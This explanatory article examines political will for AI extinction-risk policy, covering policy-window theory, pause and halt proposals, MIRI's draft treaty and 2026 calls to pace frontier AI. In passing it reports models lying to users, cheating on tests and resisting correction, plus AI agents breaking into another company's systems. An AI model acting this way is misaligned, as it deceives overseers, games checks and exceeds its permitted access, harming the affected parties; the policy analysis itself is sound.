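# Political will for action on AI extinction risk: warning signs, pauses, compute limits and shutdowns

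## How an idea becomes politically possible, and how AI extinction risk got there

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people escapes human control and kills everyone. For decades, only a few philosophers, computer scientists and novelists discussed it. In 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies publicly acknowledged it, and politicians had to decide what, if anything, to do about it. Proposals since then range from safety tests to treaties that would stop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from becoming more capable.

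Whether governments adopt any of these proposals depends on political will. In the strict sense, this exists when enough decision-makers believe that a problem is real, want a particular remedy and are willing to accept its downsides. A minister may believe in the danger but dislike every proposed remedy, or favor a remedy but be unwilling to lose an election over it. Two ideas from political science help distinguish these cases: the Overton window, which is the range of policies politicians can support without serious political risk, and John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, which concerns when one of those policies becomes law.

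### The Overton window

In the mid-1990s, donors to the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wondered why they should give money to an organisation that had no vote in the legislature. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president there, came up with "the window of political possibility" to answer them, his colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in an interview for On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*. The Center named the idea after Overton when he died in 2003.

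Russell (2006), the Mackinac Center's earliest published account for general readers, arranges every possible policy on an issue along an upright yardstick. For education, a complete government monopoly is at the bottom and full parental choice is at the top. At any given time, only one stretch of the yardstick, the window, is politically possible. A politician may prefer a policy outside the window, and may even be right about it, but anyone who champions it risks losing office, so most stay inside. Politicians can move the window by endorsing something beyond it, but the Center considers this rare and describes them as "more followers than they are leaders". Campaigners, churches, families, the media and think tanks are responsible for most shifts, which usually take many years.

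Overton's favourite example was charter schools in Michigan, which receive public money but run themselves. In the 1980s no politician there could seriously propose them. As parents learned about such schools elsewhere, the idea became safe to support, and then law. The lower edge of the window rose too, so politicians who proposed new restrictions on home schooling were likely to lose votes. Sometimes an event changes what voters will accept in weeks, when persuasion would take decades. Lehman's example, in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, is the COVID-19 pandemic, when voters accepted closures and travel bans that they would have rejected a month earlier.

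The Overton window describes what is politically acceptable at a given moment. The theory does not predict which way the window will move next, or when, and Lehman calls even the position of its edges "a judgment call". During the 2016 presidential campaign, The New Republic objected that the theory explains more about the activists who supposedly move the window than about the voters who change their minds. The magazine added that in a polarised country each party may have its own window and the nation none. An idea can also become acceptable without being true. The Mackinac Center itself counts the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction among the errors that have shifted a window. AI extinction risk was once disreputable to discuss and later became respectable, but neither status is evidence of whether the danger is real.

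Many people also take the Overton window for a bargaining tactic, in which you demand something outrageous so that what you really want looks moderate. The television presenter Rachel Maddow explained it to her viewers that way. Lehman replied, "It's not a negotiating technique." Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls the bargaining version a "mutant strain" with no evidence behind it, and warns of backlash. It argues that calls to abolish the police made ordinary police reform look riskier to Democratic leaders. It accepts that Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer health care made Joe Biden's plan look moderate, but argues that this worked because single-payer is a serious policy that other countries have. The disagreement matters for AI because the demands made in 2023 ranged from a six-month delay to air strikes on data centres.

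### Policy windows and focusing events

An idea can be acceptable for years without becoming law. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation based on three streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers think they should act on. The policy stream consists of the solutions that officials, academics and interest groups are working on. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that Kingdon rejected the sequence in which a government notices a problem, its officials work out the options and a minister picks the best one. Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, while a workable solution takes years to develop, so the solution often has to exist before anyone looks for it.

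Large changes become possible when the streams meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. People he called "policy entrepreneurs" still have to connect the streams, which they do by keeping a favoured proposal ready and waiting for a problem to attach it to. To be ready, a proposal must have survived a long process of "softening", in which specialists test whether it would work, what it would cost and whether elected officials would accept it. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon's framework also implies, counterintuitively, that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only once they know that a solution exists.

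Later scholars divided the window in two. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that a problem and a proposal first meet in an "agenda window". The proposal then needs a "decision window", where veto powers, party dynamics and numbers in the legislature determine whether it passes. Many issues get through the agenda window but not the decision window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that researchers use the framework's terms without agreeing on what they mean. That makes it easy to find three converging streams behind any law that passed, but hard to predict which bills will pass.

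A focusing event is a sudden event, usually an accident or natural disaster, that draws attention to an issue. Thomas Birkland, who studied many of them, found that they do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the issue, whether the cause and harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland criticised his own early models for concentrating on the event and leaving out the state of the policy and politics streams.

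OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was an unusual focusing event because it was a product launch, not an accident. It let anyone with a web browser try an advanced AI model, and about 100 million people did so within two months. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users up to 1 February 2023. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join the conversation early and view ChatGPT positively, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The overall tone became more negative mainly because these sceptics joined, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. This shows how an event can change a debate by changing who takes part in it, though the data cover only two months on one platform and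 concern a chatbot, not extinction.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined Swedish newspaper opinion pieces from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary finding was that academics were steering the AI debate while the political parties stayed fairly quiet. This roughly fits Overton's account.

People could associate ChatGPT with cheating in schools, lost jobs, false news or the end of human control, and which problem they focused on had consequences. Signé cites research by Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the US Congress's agenda when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Solutions were also further developed for some problems than for others. The European Union had been working on a general AI law since 2021 and could amend its draft to cover chatbots, but nobody had a comparable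 draft for extinction risk.

### The extinction argument and the vocabulary of stopping

The argument starts from the fact that several companies want to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after being switched off. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction. If it succeeded, people could not learn from the mistake and try again, a point the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed in TIME. Critics dispute the claim that AI systems would seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of it and argues that a policy response on the present scale needs a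 correspondingly strong argument. Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today and serves the companies' interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the premises of that objection one by one. It notes, for instance, that executives are prominent in AI policy but are not the only voices, and that companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation without invoking extinction. The dispute over power-seeking is harder to settle because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

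People who accept the argument still disagree about what should stop. Suppose a company is training a new model in one data centre while last year's model serves customers from another. Under *pacing*, the company keeps training but deliberately goes slower, perhaps with longer checks between models. A *pause* stops the training until a stated date or until a stated condition holds. A *halt* stops it with no end date. All three leave last year's model running. A *shutdown* switches off systems or data centres that are already running, so it would affect last year's model too. A *ban* is a law or treaty that forbids a certain kind of system, whether or not anyone is building one yet. It may be permanent or may lapse when certain conditions hold. Campaigners and journalists often say "pause" when they mean a halt, so it helps to check in each case what would allow the work to restart.

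### What could be said, and by whom, from 2023 to June 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The proposed pause was narrow, since other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market (Future of Life Institute, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). On 29 March Hendrix (2023) counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The number later passed 30,000, but no leading laboratory paused.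 Also on 29 March, the British government published its own plans for AI, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

Yudkowsky's TIME article, which he signed alone, also appeared on 29 March. He thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, end all large training runs worldwide, including military ones, and set a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years. He also wanted them to track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In the terms above, this was a worldwide halt and ban, along with a shutdown of the clusters. A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing, and some people who shared his fears objected strongly to the passage about air strikes.

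In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. None of the three company heads had signed the March letter.

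The dates fit two explanations equally well. Yudkowsky's demands may have made a milder text respectable, as in the bargaining trick, or people may have been persuaded in the ordinary way, since GPT-4 had come out in March and Hinton carried more authority than any campaigner. The May statement was hardly a compromise between the six-month pause and the air strikes, because it contained no demand. It put the problem on the agenda without committing anyone to a remedy or a sacrifice, which is surely part of why company heads could sign it.

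In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety, only months after his government had promised to regulate AI lightly. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the US government. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes to test new models.

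Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) set a standard for it in *Taking control*, a paper from the campaign group ControlAI. They wrote that an adequate summit would acknowledge the extinction risk by name and agree in principle to limit the scaling-up of AI models, while an excellent one would adopt concrete limits. Voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves would, in their view, be insufficient. Bletchley fell short of that standard. Miotti and Wasil also proposed a global ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, which they estimated to be roughly the scale of ChatGPT, and a "kill switch" that officials would test in regular drills. But these ideas were new and had been through little of the softening that Kingdon thought a proposal needs.

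California came closest to turning concern about AI extinction risk into binding law in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The bill would not have banned training or required developers to pause or slow it. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size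 and cost without regard to how risky their use was. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that focused on transparency.

SB 1047 clearly illustrates Signé's distinction. The problem had reached the agenda, a solution had been drafted, and a majority of legislators voted for it. The bill then failed in the decision window because one official vetoed it. It is weaker evidence about the Overton window, but legislators who voted for it safely kept their seats, which suggests that the bill was inside that window, at least in California.

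**January to October 2025.** In Washington, action on AI risk became less politically acceptable. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

In October the Future of Life Institute made a bigger demand than it had in 2023. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. By June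 2026 no country had enacted such a ban.

**May and June 2026.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a "fringe concern" that became a mainstream political priority in under three years. That is a fair description of what people could say, but it overstates what governments would do. In 2023 a call to prohibit superintelligence came mostly from specialists whom few politicians had heard of, and by late 2025 it had support from a former national security adviser and leading figures of the populist right. But much of the paper's evidence is the 2023 executive order, which Trump had since revoked, and institutes that could test models but had no power to stop them. The paper also concedes that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

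### Four positions

By mid-2026 the proposals had settled into four broad positions. Some people want governments to halt frontier AI now, by treaty, because the first unmistakable sign of danger may come too late to act on. Others would slow development without stopping it, so that safety research and the law can catch up. A third group would build the means to stop before any emergency, and use them only on agreed evidence. This group favours if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated sign of danger appears. Opponents of any pause argue that stopping would give up large benefits and let less careful rivals take the lead.

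Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that people take as a sign of much worse to come, would arrive in time and lead to lasting controls. People would also have to agree on what it meant, and their ability to do so was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. A halt or an enforced slowdown needs voters who care enough to reward politicians for it, governments with the legal power to order it, and a way to enforce the order. Most proposals rely on controlling computing power, which works well only as long as dangerous models need enormous quantities of it. Opponents of a pause also doubt that China would keep to one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead rival states to a moratorium, since a country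 that loses control of its own superintelligence has not won anything.

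## The case for halting advanced AI by treaty now

People who want an immediate halt think it is too risky to wait for proof of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, made this case in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement detailing what a halt would involve. The campaign groups PauseAI, which organises members of the public, and ControlAI, which mainly briefs legislators, want much the same outcome.

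### Why stop before anything goes wrong

The case for a halt rests on four premises. Two come from the general argument about extinction, which holds that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence and that people would not get a second try. The other two are that nobody can tell, before training a model, which dangerous abilities it will have, and that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. If all four are true, governments everywhere have to act before a dangerous system exists. They also have to set the limits low, because a limit that is too loose could lead to human extinction, while one that is too strict would only sacrifice some useful technology.

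The evidence that nobody can align a superintelligence comes mostly from today's models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that an automated process produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers. No engineer can read a goal in those numbers or put one there by hand. Developers have tried, without complete success, to stop their models from lying to users, cheating on tests and giving forbidden help in response to cleverly worded requests. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but the claim that a more capable model would try to disempower people depends on the disputed argument about power-seeking.

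Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI developers are poorly placed to learn from failure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they recall the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a smaller AI disaster would prompt the right response, since the system responsible would be much weaker than the one they fear.

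MIRI wants to limit training because nobody can forecast what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but since they can't be forecast, they use computing power as a stand-in. They also reject pausing later, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, officials have to control everyone who runs it. That is much more invasive than controlling the few organisations able to train one.

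Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task, though most respondents to that question gave a lower figure. But governments already strictly regulate risks, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is fair but limited, because engineers can base estimates of reactor risk partly on how real components fail, while the survey records opinions about systems that nobody has built.

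### Where the advocates differ

The groups disagree about what exactly to forbid and what would allow the work to restart.

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, that would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. The ban would cover models that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 operations to train, or were likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. PauseAI wanted individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once, but conceded that none would hold back for long if its rivals did not. The proposal is close to a halt, because nobody can yet guarantee that such systems are safe. PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, in which case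 the ban would be permanent.

ControlAI starts with national law. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* calls for bans on superintelligence and on abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Developers would need a licence for advanced AI. Before running a system, they would have to show that it would not use forbidden abilities. ControlAI drafted a British bill along these lines, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences that could carry prison sentences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills like this, which lack government backing, rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban of their own and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is working,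 according to a summary from Sanders's office.

A ban on abilities is easier to explain to a legislator than a ban on operations. But it is harder to enforce in advance if MIRI is right that nobody can predict a model's abilities, because a regulator might discover the offence only after training. ControlAI would put the burden of proof on the developer, though that still requires a test that regulators trust.

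MIRI and ControlAI also differ in their long-term aims. MIRI hopes that people will one day build superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI staff published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, has since said that he and his colleagues are unsure whether the work after a ban should include finding a safe way to build it. MIRI's position on when to halt has also changed. Its earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favoured first building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict AI internationally, and halting later.

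### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

The draft has fifteen articles. In Article I, governments promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Most of the other articles cover how to stop AI from getting close to superintelligence. Article II sets the main limits, with training measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and hardware measured in multiples of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip.

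| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | 16 H100s or the equivalent | The chips must be in a registered, monitored facility |

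**Training (Article IV).** The cap of 10^24 operations is deliberately below the state of the art. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. The cap is also ten times stricter than PauseAI's limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

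Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present, and either could refuse, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized training runs. Officials could also pause a run already under way. Training below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

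**Chips (Articles V to VII).** The figure of 16 chips follows from the training caps. At half its theoretical speed, using the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with unregistered chips would be slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in less than three hours.

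Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but officials would move smaller clusters into shared facilities. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. The paper's own timetable is looser. It covers clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. Officials would also track new chips from the factory and check how registered chips were being used. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use officials could not check.

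Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is the most unusual part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike having to include it. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, so a cap on computing power would not work for long on its own. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across scattered chips, and on designing or making better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching the rest. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses would remain legal.

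To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they also estimate that tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

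**Inspection and force (Articles X to XII).** A government that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide on the request by consensus. Under this draft, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

Under the proposed treaty, if a country or company seemed to be building superintelligence, governments could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities, even in countries that never signed. A government using force would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the other signatories would promise not to retaliate. Yudkowsky proposed air strikes in 2023, and the treaty would set a legal procedure for them, with a review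 by the Council afterwards.

**Duration (Articles XIV and XV).** The agreement would have no end date, but the Council would review it every three years and could amend it. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but few governments would want to, because they would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters.

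### Would leaders who understood the danger act?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they kept that admission when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They argue that the US and Chinese governments are not yet worried enough, but would act if they understood the risk. In a May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI adds that many policies seem impossible until they suddenly become possible, and that a near miss, a surge of public support or better-informed policymakers could each quickly create the political will. Kingdon calls this kind of opportunity for a proposal that is already drafted a policy window.

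The paper proposes starting with modest steps. The United States and China would first declare that neither will start AI cyberattacks on the other's power grids, hospitals or banks, and would begin tracking chips. Next they would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that, before the full agreement took effect and other countries joined. This is more realistic than expecting two rivals to sign fifteen articles at once, but it is in tension with the argument for urgency, because if nobody can tell when training will produce something dangerous, it may happen while the two countries are still exchanging reports.

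The claim that understanding leads to action has some support. ControlAI says that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed during a pilot in Britain publicly backed its campaign. By 5 May 2026, the campaign had 125 supporters across the British legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. However, lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be unusually open to the message, and the statement that supporters signed asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a halt.

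There is also evidence that convincing leaders of the danger would not be enough. PauseAI recalls a member of the European Parliament who told its campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Elon Musk's remark that AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation's existence, yet both men run companies that are building AI. Scher and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by stopping alone. But governments face the same problem. Even if a better briefing convinced them of the danger, they would still need to trust each other's promises.

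### What critics reject

Some critics think it is far too early for a halt. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who likened the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Scher and colleagues reply that waiting makes a halt harder, because there will be more chips to find and governments may build secret data centres. That is a good reason to start counting chips early, but it justifies stopping all frontier training only if the danger could arrive before anyone recognises it, which LeCun disputes.

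Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems about as capable as people could quickly do decades of alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this "might work" if companies had a detailed plan and took much more care. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer an agreement with no end date because leaders can end a long halt early, while a short one may expire before the work is done.

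Another objection is that there would be more than one chance, because societies usually adapt to dangerous technology by building defences. The authors reply that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and that defences can arrive too late even where they would eventually succeed. They also think a halt could work without every country taking part. They estimate that the United States acting alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect development elsewhere.

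Liberals should be troubled most that the agreement would give governments lists of researchers, power over what they may publish and control of the largest computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian could abuse these powers. They think that carrying on as now is worse, because if a company aligned a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers and international oversight as safeguards. Their argument is less persuasive if superintelligence is not expected soon, as a sceptic like LeCun believes, because the surveillance would begin at once and the tyranny it is meant to prevent could not arise until someone built superintelligence.

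Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would also give up useful abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. People could still use existing models and develop AI for particular purposes such as self-driving cars. But the cap on further training would prevent developers from ever substantially improving those models, and the cap on new models would prevent them from building replacements at the same scale. Scher and colleagues judge the halt worth these losses but do not estimate them, and over several decades they could be very large. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues would accept a verified deal between the United States and China, but not losses on that scale. Under their plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, AI development would continue slowly enough for superintelligence to arrive in 2040, and the economy would grow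 rapidly in the meantime.

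## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Many of the people who build frontier AI favour slowing its development and would use the extra time to make it safer. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI laboratories endorsed the idea within a single day. No proposal to halt development has had comparable support inside the industry.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems.

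The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown across the whole industry. They did not list the tools, but these would have to include some way for one company or country to check that another had slowed down. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

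Supporters of a slowdown think no company will slow down alone, because competitive pressure is intense, and countries are in the same position. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic gains by carrying on, because it can take OpenAI's customers. If OpenAI carries on, Anthropic falls behind unless it does the same. OpenAI faces the same choice, so neither slows down, even if both would prefer that both did. A rule that binds every company, with inspectors to enforce it, would remove the problem.

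Some signatories added comments. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Signing required little of these people, since the statement did not commit their employers to anything. But it proposed a remedy, unlike the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

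### Amodei's September essay

Amodei came to this view recently. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026,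 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up of its own in October, according to Decrypt, but by the end of November it was crediting self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The acceleration Amodei described seems real, but nobody has measured it precisely.

His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers and running them as a network.

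Amodei still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk in that time.

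This argument works well for laboratory research but less well for politics. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to debate how to use AI. That was as good a reason for delay in 2023 as it is now, and legislators who had started then would have had three more years to work out a law.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge whether its models and training processes were sound. The other steps depend on this one because rivals have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In October it announced that six METR staff had such access, and that Anthropic could require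 narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The heads of other AI companies responded quickly. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives these times and notes that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.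 Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA supplies most of them with chips, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
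2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even a training run inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
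5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is the most novel. AI companies have used their models for years to write code and filter data, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the process. The waiting period would limit how fast companies could move toward this, without requiring anyone to decide exactly which uses of AI in research are dangerous.

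Anthropic had already begun doing some of this voluntarily. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempted misuse. More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had moved earlier.

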